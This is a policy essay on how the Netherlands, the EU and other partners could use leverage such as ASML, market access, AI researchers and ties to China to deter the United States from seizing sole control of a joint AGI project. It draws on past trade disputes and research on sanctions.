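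Defence is the most dangerous field for the partners. In 2025 the United States stopped sending Ukraine intelligence and weapons, and some Europeans began to worry that it could do the same to them. Rumours spread that Washington could switch off their American F-35 fighters. CSIS points out that the US government could affect a much wider range of weapons, less dramatically, by no longer approving licences for the American technology inside them. Even Sweden's Gripen fighter contains a lot of this technology. France depends on it least.

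European countries could respond by withholding the parts they make for the F-35 or by no longer buying American weapons. CSIS still judges that the United States has far more leverage than they do in defence, where retaliation would have the worst consequences. But CSIS thinks economic dependence across the Atlantic is less one-sided than it first appears, since the EU could tax or restrict American technology companies if enough member states voted for it.

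This leverage would weaken each time the United States used it, because every threat to withdraw a security guarantee makes allies trust the guarantee less. In 2025 the United States was already planning large troop withdrawals from Europe, and European governments were spending more to manage without American protection. A country that no longer expects that protection has less reason to obey to keep it. But replacing American weapons and intelligence would take many years, and a dispute over AGI might come sooner.

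### Seizing ASML

The FDPR cannot make ASML supply American factories, but an American owner could. Europe 2031, a fictional scenario written to warn European governments about falling behind in AI, ends with the United States trying to take over the company.

In the story, Washington presses the Dutch in 2028 to stop selling older DUV machines to China. Other EU countries offer little help, the Netherlands gives in, and Europe gets nothing in return. By 2031 ASML is Europe's only remaining leverage in the race between the United States and China. The White House sees Europe drifting towards China and issues an ultimatum demanding direct control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or face isolation.

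An ultimatum of this kind would serve American interests better than a ban on ASML's sales. A ban would stop machines from reaching customers, including those who make American chips, while control of the company would maintain the supply and permanently end the Dutch threat. Part of ASML is already in the United States, in San Diego, San Jose and Connecticut, but the rest would be hard to take without Dutch cooperation. ASML assembles its machines in Veldhoven, Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, and the engineers could refuse to work for a new owner. To get that cooperation, Washington would need to threaten to withdraw everything else it could from Europe.

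Events have already differed from the scenario in two ways. The pressure over older DUV machines came in 2026, two years earlier, and other European governments publicly sided with the Dutch. Those governments have not yet had to decide how much they would do to support them.

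## When has economic pressure made Washington back down?

Washington has backed down in at least three disputes in which other governments resisted. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, European governments opposed American tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, and some of the same governments refused to obey American controls on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. The talks over DUV machines don't show how Washington responds to resistance, because the Dutch never threatened to retaliate.

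| | Rare earths, 2025 | Greenland, 2026 | Siberian pipeline, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side did | Cut exports of minerals that American factories need | Prepared tariffs on about $100 billion of American exports | Told its firms to ignore American controls |
| Cost to the other side | Some lost mineral sales, on top of tariffs it already faced | None yet, but it risked a trade war with its protector | American penalties on a few firms |
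| Cost to the United States | Shortages in defence and civilian industry | Falling share and bond prices | A leaking embargo and a quarrel inside NATO |
| What Washington then did | Cut tariffs and relaxed some chip controls | Withdrew its tariff threat after four days | Lifted the controls after five months |
| What else could explain it | Pressure from importers and Nvidia | Markets, Congress and NATO diplomacy | Pressure from exporters and events in Poland |

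### Rare earths, 2025

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. In April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. China also sharply reduced its exports of germanium and other critical materials that year, according to *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the EU's security research institute (Teer 2025). The cuts affected most countries, including many that had no dispute with China.

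American defence and civilian industries ran short of rare earths, and Washington made concessions in stages. In May it cut its tariffs on most Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. In July it said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a less powerful AI chip that it had banned a few months earlier. China announced much wider export controls on 9 October. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended those controls for twelve months, and the United States in turn postponed its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 as well.

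Teer points out that two American administrations had treated ever stricter technology controls as non-negotiable. China therefore got Washington to reverse steps it had already taken, which Schelling considered harder than preventing them.

Washington had other reasons to back down. Tariffs of 145% came close to a ban on trade, and American importers wanted them lifted. Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back, and the US government arranged to collect 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue in China and later 25% on each H200 sale. Teer adds that Trump had little personal interest in containing Chinese technology. These reasons help explain why Trump was willing to trade away chip controls, but the minerals probably determined the timing. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly tied the H20 decision to the agreement on rare-earth magnets.

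American allies would find this hard to repeat. China could mine and refine its rare earths without American parts, so Washington had nothing comparable to withhold in return. By Teer's figures, China produces 98% of the world's gallium, 94% of its germanium and 71% of its mined rare earths. ASML has an even larger share of its market, making all of the world's EUV machines, but it needs a light source from San Diego.

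China also had less to lose. Teer describes the minerals as barely profitable or even unprofitable, which makes the lost trade (*c* in the game) small. China already faced US tariffs before it cut exports, so much of the American retaliation (*r*) had already happened. Raising the tariffs above 145% would have stopped little additional trade. A Dutch government considering an embargo on the United States would still face nearly all of the retaliation.

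China also does not rely on American protection, so Washington could not threaten to withdraw troops or stop maintaining China's fighter aircraft. Casteels writes in Tech Policy Press that the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets, components and regulatory alignment than the United States has for Dutch consent.

Japan, with its photoresist, comes closest to China's position, but it relies on American forces for its defense. Beijing was also willing to hurt bystanders. A Japanese cutoff would hit Taiwan and South Korea first, and in a joint project some of those bystanders would be fellow members whose help Japan would need.

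### Greenland, January 2026

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. On Saturday 17 January 2026, Trump said he would put tariffs of 10% on goods from eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. The tariffs were to start on 1 February and rise to 25% on 1 June unless he got a deal to buy the island, according to Lowenkron and Sjolin's *Trump backs off Greenland tariffs, citing ‘framework’ deal*. The following Wednesday, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out taking Greenland by force, and hours later he dropped the tariffs.

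In between, the Europeans had made several threats. After a trade deal in 2025, they had suspended a package of tariffs on about $100 billion of American exports. According to Fortune (2026), the suspension would expire on 7 February unless the European Commission extended it. If the Commission did nothing, retaliation would therefore begin within a week of the American tariffs, which is the kind of arrangement Schelling recommends. Murphy and Echikson of the Center for European Policy Analysis write that Germany joined France in supporting the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law against economic blackmail. The European Parliament's trade committee also froze approval of the trade deal.

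Support for retaliation had limits. The Dutch foreign minister, David van Weel, warned the EU against strong countermeasures, according to Dutch News' *Van Weel* (2026). Murphy and Echikson report that other governments worried that retaliation could undermine Ukraine.

When Trump withdrew his tariffs, the EU had not yet collected any new tariffs of its own, but American shares had fallen by 2.1% on Tuesday. AP's *Stock market cuts through to Trump on Greenland* (2026) concludes that investors appeared to have reached Trump with a message he was not hearing from European leaders. In his speech, Trump complained about the fall but denied that it had changed his mind. He said he had dropped the tariffs because he had "pretty much a concept of a deal".

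The timing supports AP's view. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Tariff Backpedal Rewards Faithful TACO Dip Buyers* (2026) notes that Trump backed off less than 24 hours after the sell-off, though it was much smaller than some people had thought necessary. Brookings points out that he had also retreated in spring 2025, after markets fell in response to his worldwide tariffs. But the timing fits other explanations too. American markets were closed on the Monday for a holiday, so their first chance to react came just before Trump was already due to meet European leaders.

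Greenland was also not the only cause of the sell-off, according to the economist Mohamed El-Erian, quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s play for Greenland blunts economic agenda at home*. The markets' effect on Washington is hard to separate from that of Europe's threats. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Art of the Arctic*, attributes the rise in American bond yields to fear of a trade war between the United States and the EU. Investors would have had less reason to fear one if they had expected Europe to give in. But they may also have worried about the American tariffs themselves, or about the future of NATO.

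Opposition at home gave Trump another reason to stop. Members of both parties in Congress opposed the plan, and the Republican congressman Don Bacon complained that it was distracting voters from economic growth. AP reports that some of Trump's officials feared the plan would spoil other foreign policy goals, including his effort to form a "Board of Peace".

Mark Rutte, by then NATO's secretary general, offered Trump a way out. The two agreed on the "framework" of a future deal on Arctic security, with few public details. Rutte's diplomacy and the pressure on Trump, which Kyiv Post presents as alternative explanations for Trump backing down, are compatible. The pressure gave Trump a reason to stop, and the framework let him claim he had got what he wanted.

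The falling market was probably the immediate cause, with Europe's threats helping to bring it about. Nobody knows whether the EU would have carried out its threats, so the outcome doesn't prove that retaliation works, though the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that advocates of a tougher line saw it that way. The American retreat lasted: in September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland were about to sign a security agreement, and the New York Times called the result "a major retreat" for Trump (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Trump Retreats On Greenland Ambitions*).

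Observers still disagree about what the dispute shows about European strength. Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) argues that economic leverage still favours Washington, which could apply pressure and withdraw it at will. The United States supplied nearly 60% of the EU's liquefied natural gas imports in 2025. *Europe’s Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Europe has more leverage than people assume, including a $10 trillion consumer market and chokepoints in uranium enrichment and turbines. But its definition of leverage, the ability to impose costs without suffering proportionate harm, ignores how much each side wants the thing in dispute, as does Dylan's second condition.

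### Did the EU plan to withhold ASML's machines?

The Wall Street Journal reportedly said that, during the dispute, the European Commission wrote a paper about denying the United States ASML's machines or servicing. If so, the EU considered the threat that matters most for AI.

The Journal's article from late January does not seem to support the claim. Sukhareva (2026), in *What If the US Cuts Off Tech to Europe?*, gives the article's title as *Europe Prepares for a Nightmare Scenario: The U.S. Blocking Access to Tech*, which describes the opposite danger. A commentary on the article, *Report Says the E.U. Is Gearing Up to Weaponize Europe’s Tech Industry*, explains that the Commission was working on a law to promote European technology, and that officials feared a White House order could cut Europe off from data centres and email. The claim may have started with this commentary, which suggests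 ASML as a weapon but notes that the Journal does not mention the company.

Others did propose using ASML as leverage. The bank Macquarie included export taxes on chipmaking equipment in a list of European options that Fortune (2026) published. The Dutch think tank DenkWerk went further and argued that the Netherlands should be ready, in extreme circumstances, to restrict ASML's exports even to the United States. According to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*, DenkWerk thinks withdrawing parts, service, calibration and software could reduce chip factories' output within weeks. China's experience with DUV machines suggests a slower decline.

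The Commission may still have written such a paper without publishing it. But a secret paper cannot deter anyone, and the Commission could not have ordered the embargo itself, because national governments decide on export licences. The Journal's article also appeared after Trump had dropped the tariffs.

By December 2026 the Dutch government had become a little less guarded. Asked whether the government would use ASML to pressure Washington over the MATCH Act, Jetten declined to say but ruled nothing out, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. "We have to be prepared for everything," he said. American officials who once thought the chance of Dutch retaliation was near zero might now think it slightly higher.

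### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The 1982 dispute is more like the one over ASML, because it was about whether American export law applied to European companies. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe, with loans from European banks and turbines from European manufacturers to pump the gas. Many of those turbines used rotors from the American company General Electric.

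After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American subsidiaries abroad and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. The ban covered contracts they had already signed.

The French, British, Italian and West German governments objected, and their companies went ahead. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms from obeying the American order. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had sold. The United States responded by banning sales of American oil and gas technology to the companies that shipped equipment. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November.

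The Europeans could defy Washington partly because they already had enough parts to start. General Electric had shipped some rotors before the ban, and the French company Alsthom had a licence to make more. Washington could punish the manufacturers but could not stop them from shipping the first turbines. ASML could defy Washington only until it ran out of American light sources.

The Europeans also had the easier task, because their companies were already fulfilling their contracts and Washington had to keep finding new punishments as the equipment shipped. Each new punishment would hurt NATO allies more than the Soviet Union, at a time when the alliance was preparing to station American missiles in western Europe.

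As with Greenland, Washington had other reasons to stop. Caterpillar had lost sales of pipe-laying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu, and a bill to end the controls narrowly failed in the House of Representatives. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in July, wanted to settle the dispute. Two days before Reagan's decision, Poland announced that it would release Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the banned trade union Solidarity. Reagan presented the decision as part of an allied agreement to tighten restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. France immediately denied being party to any such agreement, which suggests that Washington got little in exchange.

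European companies may be less willing to defy Washington today than they were in 1982. In 2018 the EU tried to protect its oil companies from renewed American sanctions on Iran by forbidding them to comply. The companies left Iran anyway. Teer writes that their managers feared an American prison more than "a slap on the wrist from Brussels". He found that Europe's chip industry also expects to comply with future American controls, whatever the EU says. A government that wants its companies to defy Washington again would have to make its own penalties frightening enough, or protect the companies from American ones.

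### The statistical record of sanctions

Three well-known disputes are a small and biased sample. Researchers have collected many more, mostly of powerful countries putting pressure on weaker ones.

The best-known collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007), which covers 204 episodes since the First World War. The book scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got its way and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. On this measure, 70 episodes (34%) succeeded. Sanctions worked in 51% of cases when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, but in only 30% when it wanted something larger, such as a new government or an end to a war.

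In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) argued that even this was too generous. He re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed in 115 cases and accepted only 5. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the other 35.

Both counts leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* found that many attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, and that those produced significantly larger concessions. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) have since published a dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes threats as well as sanctions.

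This selection problem usually makes sanctions look weaker than they are, but it can also make them look stronger. The invented example below follows 100 threats from a strong country and 100 from a weak one.

| | Strong sender | Weak sender |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes to the threat | 50 | 10 |
| Sender drops the threat | 20 | 60 |
| Sender imposes sanctions | 30 | 30 |
| Imposed sanctions that succeed | 6 | 6 |
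| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate of all threats | 56% | 16% |

The strong country usually gets its way without imposing sanctions, while the weak one usually backs down, so a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would wrongly conclude that the two were equally effective. Europe has done both. In 2025 it considered using the Anti-Coercion Instrument against Trump's tariffs but did not, and it suspended its own tariffs after reaching a deal. In 2003 President George W. Bush removed tariffs on imported steel just before the EU was due to retaliate. The European threat was again not the only pressure on Washington, since the World Trade Organization had ruled the tariffs illegal and American manufacturers disliked paying more for steel.

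Most of the evidence on sanctions concerns strong senders. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the sender's economy is usually many times larger than the target's, and the United States is the most frequent sender. The most famous case of weaker states putting economic pressure on the United States is the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, which seriously damaged the American economy. Washington worked harder for a settlement between Israel and its neighbours but did not abandon Israel.

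The success rate in these collections would therefore be a poor estimate of the partners' chances. The difference in success between modest and ambitious demands is more useful, because asking the leader to give up sole control of AGI would be among the most ambitious demands any government has made.

### From trade disputes to AGI

In both disputes with allies, the allies won by holding out, because they already had what Washington wanted to take or stop. Denmark governed Greenland, and European companies had the turbines. After a defection, the leader would have the data centres and the models, and the partners would have to make it give them back. Only China, in 2025, succeeded at a similar task, and it had strengths that the partners lack.

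Washington could also tolerate losing all three disputes, because it could later ask for Greenland again, raise tariffs again or write new export controls. A leader that gave up AGI, by contrast, might never get another chance at a decisive advantage. In the game's terms, the prize *G* was modest in these disputes, so a moderate loss was enough to outweigh it.

The partners would probably also have less help inside the United States. Investors, exporters and members of Congress opposed the Greenland tariffs and the pipeline controls because they expected to lose from them. Many of the same people might expect to gain if the United States took sole control of AGI. Shares in American AI companies could rise on the news. They could also fall if investors feared that the government would seize the companies or that foreign customers would leave, but the partners couldn't rely on a fall.

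They would have less time too. China's pressure took about a month to bring the first tariff cut and more than half a year to produce the October agreement. The pipeline dispute lasted five months after Reagan extended the controls. Washington backed down within days over Greenland, mainly because markets react faster than governments. Europe's military dependence will take far longer to change. Analysts cited in Reuters' *Greenland Galvanizes Europe to Confront New US Reality* (2026) think European forces will need years to become capable of their new tasks.

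These cases are a better guide to the years before AGI. A dispute about joining the project, where to build its data centres or an early breach of its rules would look much more like an ordinary trade dispute, especially if American leaders still saw AI as a valuable industry rather than a route to a decisive advantage. Washington might then give way to a group of allies that stayed united and made investors nervous.

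## What could partners do with markets, talent and legitimacy?

Europe could most easily make American investors nervous by restricting access to its market. The largest American technology companies earn roughly a third to a half of their revenue abroad, and an EU law in force since December 2023 would let the EU restrict their sales in a dispute.

### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) after China blocked Lithuanian exports in 2021 over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a foreign country commits economic coercion if it uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is theirs to make. The response has five steps:

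1. The European Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments vote, to confirm this. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, must agree. They normally have eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to decide whether to propose countermeasures.
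4. A committee of member states votes on the countermeasures. If it reaches no majority either way, the Commission may not adopt them, though it can amend them or go to an appeal committee.
5. The countermeasures take effect, normally within three months, unless the other country gives in first.

The process would last about fifteen months if every step took the maximum time normally allowed. The law sets no minimum, so a frightened and united EU could move much faster. It could also complete the steps while the coercion was still a threat. The countermeasures would then start on the day the other country carried out the threat, which is close to the automatic penalty that Schelling recommends.

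The law is poorly suited to a defection from a joint AGI project, because a leader that took sole control of the data centres would be taking something from its partners, not pressing them to change a decision. The EU would probably have to stretch the definition of coercion to cover it. The law would fit American retaliation much better. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's deliveries and Washington imposed tariffs until deliveries resumed, the EU could plausibly call that coercion. But of the eight partners on MacAskill's list, only the Netherlands and Germany belong to the EU.

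The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) allows countermeasures including tariffs, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts and capital markets. These must not exceed the injury to the EU. The EU can also restrict exports, even of goods already under export control. Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives ASML's advanced machines as an example. National governments normally decide on export licences, but under the ACI a large enough majority might be able to stop ASML's exports against the wishes of the Dutch government. The Dutch could challenge this in court, since the regulation leaves the division of powers between the EU and its members unchanged.

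The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI). A blog post from the University of Trier concludes that the instrument obviously failed to deter the United States. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) blames a lack of political will and considers the law itself good enough.

Part of the problem is that governments must vote on whether coercion exists before anyone has proposed a response, so fear of retaliation can stop the process at the start. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from November 2026, counts 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven countries, and twelve members appear in none. In each case, most governments would therefore have been voting to risk retaliation over coercion aimed at another country. The loss of AGI might frighten more of them,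 but those outside the project would have less to lose if it collapsed.

In October 2026, France and Germany proposed a new trade tool that would let the Commission act unless a qualified majority stopped it, according to Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian article that relays Politico. Today, Germany, Italy, Austria and Hungary could together block a finding of coercion, because they have about 36% of the EU's population. Under the proposal, opponents would need 15 countries with 65% of the population to stop the Commission, which would make European retaliation much more credible.

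The Commission plans to present its version of a new trade tool on 9 December 2026. The tool, with the working name "ReadyEU", could keep selected goods and services out of the EU, according to Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, which relays Bloomberg. European leaders have China in mind, although the proposals do not formally single out any country. In October the tool still had no legal text or agreed trigger, according to The Straits Times' *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026), and many governments may resist giving the Commission so much power.

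### American AI services in Europe

American technology companies would have a lot to lose. Microsoft earned about 49% of its revenue outside the United States in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 51% abroad in 2024, including 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Amazon's foreign share that year was about 31%. These figures include advertising, office software and online shopping, so they are only a rough guide to AI revenue. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, but that doesn't show its share of revenue, because many foreign users pay nothing.

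Bruegel's *EU targeting of digital services in tariff retaliation would present challenges* (2025) argues that the ACI cannot reach the big American platforms. They all have legal establishments in the EU, mostly in Ireland or Luxembourg, and the ACI generally treats a company with substantive business in a member state as belonging to that state. OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries.

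This seems wrong, because an exception in the regulation lets the EU extend limits on services and investment to American-owned companies established in Europe if its measures would otherwise be too easy to avoid. The Commission has to justify this and consider less restrictive alternatives. Houthoff also concludes that the EU could treat such subsidiaries as foreign. The companies would probably sue, but the EU has a legal way to restrict American AI services.

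Bruegel also warns that European users might pay for the punishment. How much they would pay depends on whether the American sellers compete with each other.

Suppose 100 Europeans might buy an AI subscription, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between €0 and €100. Serving each customer costs €40. A single seller would earn the most by charging €70, which 30 people would pay. If the EU taxed each subscription by €20, the seller would do best to charge €80 and keep 20 customers. Its profit would fall from €900 to €400. European customers would be €250 worse off, but the EU would collect €400, leaving Europe €150 better off overall. If several sellers competed, the price before the tax would be close to €40 and Europeans would pay the whole tax.

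| | Europe's gain or loss | American sellers' lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on a single seller | +€150 | €500 |
| Ban on a single seller | –€450 | €900 |
| Tax on competing sellers | –€200 | €0 |
| Ban on competing sellers | –€1,800 | €0 |

A tax on a company with large profit margins can therefore be a cheap and credible threat, at least before counting American retaliation. A ban is much less credible because it deprives Europeans of something they want. A ban on American cloud computing would be especially painful because Europeans buy most of their cloud services from American companies. CSIS points out that when two European companies do business, at least one of them probably runs on American infrastructure. The EU could exclude American companies from new public contracts and leave existing services alone, but this would hurt those companies only slowly.

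The EU could also stop protecting American intellectual property. This would cost European users little at first, since they could copy what they now pay for. In 2007 the World Trade Organization allowed a much weaker country, Antigua and Barbuda, to suspend up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights in a dispute over online gambling. Antigua seems never to have used the right, and the United States did not restore the market access Antigua wanted. The measure would be even weaker against an AI company, because it protects its most valuable property, the model weights, by keeping them secret.

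Washington has already shown how it might respond. EUISS, the EU's security research institute, describes an American memo that provided for extra tariffs after the Commission threatened to use the ACI against American technology companies. This pressure seems to have had some effect. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Trump's tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months. The Commission's top competition official denied that such pressure keeps it from opening investigations, and in July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, a substantial penalty but a far weaker measure than closing the market.

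### Foreign customers after AGI

American AI companies need foreign customers most while they are still building AGI. Their investors pay for data centres partly because they expect worldwide sales, so losing Europe would make the next data centre harder to finance. A government that already had AGI could run it on existing data centres, and might earn more from using it at home than from selling access abroad.

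Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a reason to think that foreign economies would stay important for longer. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands to produce most things of value. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often capture only a small share of what it earns for others, and competing AI companies would bid down their prices. Most of the factories, workers and know-how are outside the United States, so much of the economic gain from AI would go to people there too.

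Davidson presents this as a hope for countries that keep their access to American AI. It depends partly on competition between American AI companies, which a defection could end if the US government took control of them. The government would then be the single seller in the example above and could charge far more than its costs. The EU's tax would work better against such a seller, but the seller would also be freer to stop selling.

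Factories would still matter for a while. The United States has about a sixth of the world's manufacturing, and Japan, Germany and South Korea together have about an eighth. A leader with AGI might quickly design better robots and power stations, but it would need factories to build them. Forethought's plan for an international project mentions the possibility of an economy that doubles every year. If American manufacturing doubled every year while everyone else's did not grow, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in about two years and four months.

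During that time, the partners could refuse to sell machine tools, electrical equipment and other industrial goods. This would be a better threat than refusing to buy American AI, because the leader would need the goods to turn its lead into physical power. But China does nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing, more than any other country, so the partners could not control the supply by themselves.

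Davidson recommends that partners use more American AI, because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off. He also wants partners to host data centres in return for guaranteed access, and to buy shares in the companies. Investors and companies with a lot of foreign business would have their own reasons to oppose defection. But heavier use would also make partners easier to punish, since Washington could cut off their access.

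### Researchers from abroad

Foreign researchers do much of the work in American AI. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the American think tank MacroPolo, sampled papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022 and assigned each author to the country of their first degree. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% came from China, 37% from the United States and the remaining quarter from other countries.

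The sample includes universities as well as companies, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. AI companies do not usually publish their researchers' citizenship. In July 2025 the investor Deedy Das posted a list of 44 people on Meta's new superintelligence team, which he attributed to an anonymous Meta employee. The list described half of them as Chinese and three-quarters as first-generation immigrants. If these figures are roughly right, American AI depends heavily on immigrants, but the partners cannot recall most of them.

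Suppose half of the remaining quarter of researchers in MacroPolo's data came from partner countries, and a quarter of those obeyed an order to leave. The United States would lose about 3% of its best researchers, which could still hurt if they included the leaders of important teams.

A government can't recall private citizens the way it recalls diplomats and soldiers, but it could make it a crime for them to work on American AI, because international law generally lets states regulate what their citizens do abroad. The United States did something similar in October 2022, when it required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Many of them stopped work almost at once, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

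That ban worked partly because the Americans wanted to be able to go home and the chip companies needed the US government's goodwill. A German researcher in San Francisco could ignore a German ban for years if she did not need to return. Germany could fine her, seize property she owned there or prosecute her when she visited. It could not make American police arrest her, and the United States would have no reason to extradite her. Human rights law also protects the right to leave one's country, with some exceptions for national security.

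She could also eventually change citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had given up his American citizenship by 2025. Washington could make this easier by offering permanent residence to any researcher whose government threatened them. Some researchers already have permanent residence, or have American spouses and children.

Most would also have professional reasons to stay. American companies have the most compute and pay salaries that the partners could not match. A 2019 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, found that more than four-fifths of foreign students with American AI doctorates stayed after graduating. Those were ordinary career choices, and a serious breach between allies might change some minds. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers might become nervous about helping to build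 AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant.

But few scientists left the Manhattan Project over such worries. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, resigned in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience.

Britain could do more by acting at home. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and a British law could stop frontier research there, so Britain would not need to persuade anyone to leave California. One reader of Davidson's essay suggests that Britain could even take over DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, which are both registered in the UK. Google could continue the work in the United States with copies of the models, but it would lose the researchers who chose to stay in Britain. These measures would have to come before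 AGI could do the missing researchers' work.

### The cost of disapproval

A leader that broke its agreement would also lose legitimacy, meaning other governments and many Americans would stop accepting its control of AGI as rightful. That loss would hurt only if people acted on it. Allies could close military bases or stop sharing intelligence. American politicians, judges and AI researchers could obstruct the government from within, and other countries could refuse to help it in later disputes.

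The 2003 Iraq war is a good test because the United States went ahead despite strong opposition from France, Germany and many other countries. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of about 62,000 American troops, even though Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division had to go through Kuwait instead and missed most of the invasion. Allies had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, but American taxpayers paid for most of the 2003 war.

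These costs were large, but they did not stop the invasion. Germany opposed the war but still let American forces use its airspace and their bases there. It had good reason to, since those forces also defended Germany. Partners in an AGI project would also find it hard to withhold help from a country they depend on. Britain and Australia, for example, host important American intelligence stations but depend on the intelligence they get in return.

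Polls from the same weeks show how quickly the public can accept an unapproved action. Shortly before the invasion, nearly six in ten Americans told Gallup they would support invading within two weeks. Support was 54% if the UN Security Council rejected the invasion and 47% if the United States did not seek a vote. President Bush then withdrew his proposed resolution without a vote. Gallup found 72% in favour of the war in its first days.

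In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied American military disputes from 1945 to 2001. Presidents usually become more popular at the start of such a dispute, and the increase was up to nine percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the United States. The Council may have supported causes that Americans already liked, so its approval may not explain the whole difference. Support from regional security organisations had no significant effect, which suggests that a group of allies might struggle to influence American voters. The partners also could not get the Security Council to condemn the United States, because Washington has a veto.

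Experiments suggest that allied criticism carries somewhat more weight. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, randomly varied what Americans read about the Paris climate agreement. Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the agreement, especially when the critics had kept their own promises. Partners could therefore make their criticism more effective by obeying the project's rules themselves. But Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, found that Americans with firm views on trade hardly reacted when they learned that a policy would break an agreement. Americans would probably also hold firm views for and against sole American control of AGI, so allied criticism might change few minds.

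American courts might be a bigger obstacle than public opinion. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and he returned the mills. An AI company could bring a similar case if the government took its data centres without authority from Congress. The partners would have a weaker claim, because American courts generally enforce a treaty only if the treaty itself or an act of Congress makes its terms domestic law. Congress could also pass a law approving the seizure, and two months might be too long to wait for a ruling.

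AI researchers can act faster than judges. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. But they were defending their company and had been promised jobs at Microsoft. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

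A government can also pressure a company that resists. Davidson mentions that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that the government could not use its AI for legal mass surveillance. Staff would also lose much of their bargaining power once AI systems could replace them. A secret defection would be hardest for staff to stop if only a few people knew about it until AGI was ready.

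Diplomatic trouble might last longer. The United States needs other governments to enforce sanctions, vote with it and restrict exports to China. They could withdraw that help without closing a base or breaking a contract. For AI, the most important help is restricting sales of chip technology to China.

### Turning to China

Davidson thinks American allies should be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them the frontier AI they need for their security. The United States needs their help to win the AI race, and he considers it unclear which country would develop superintelligence first. If the United States gives them nothing in return, he sees no reason for them to keep sending it chips or supporting it diplomatically. He suggests they build a relationship with China in advance, so they could credibly threaten to sell China chips and chipmaking machines instead. He admits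 the idea is far outside mainstream politics today.

The threat, also one of MacAskill's sticks, has one large advantage over a tariff or a talent ban, because it might take away the prize (a high *d* in the game). A leader gets a decisive advantage only if nobody else catches up, and chips would help China catch up.

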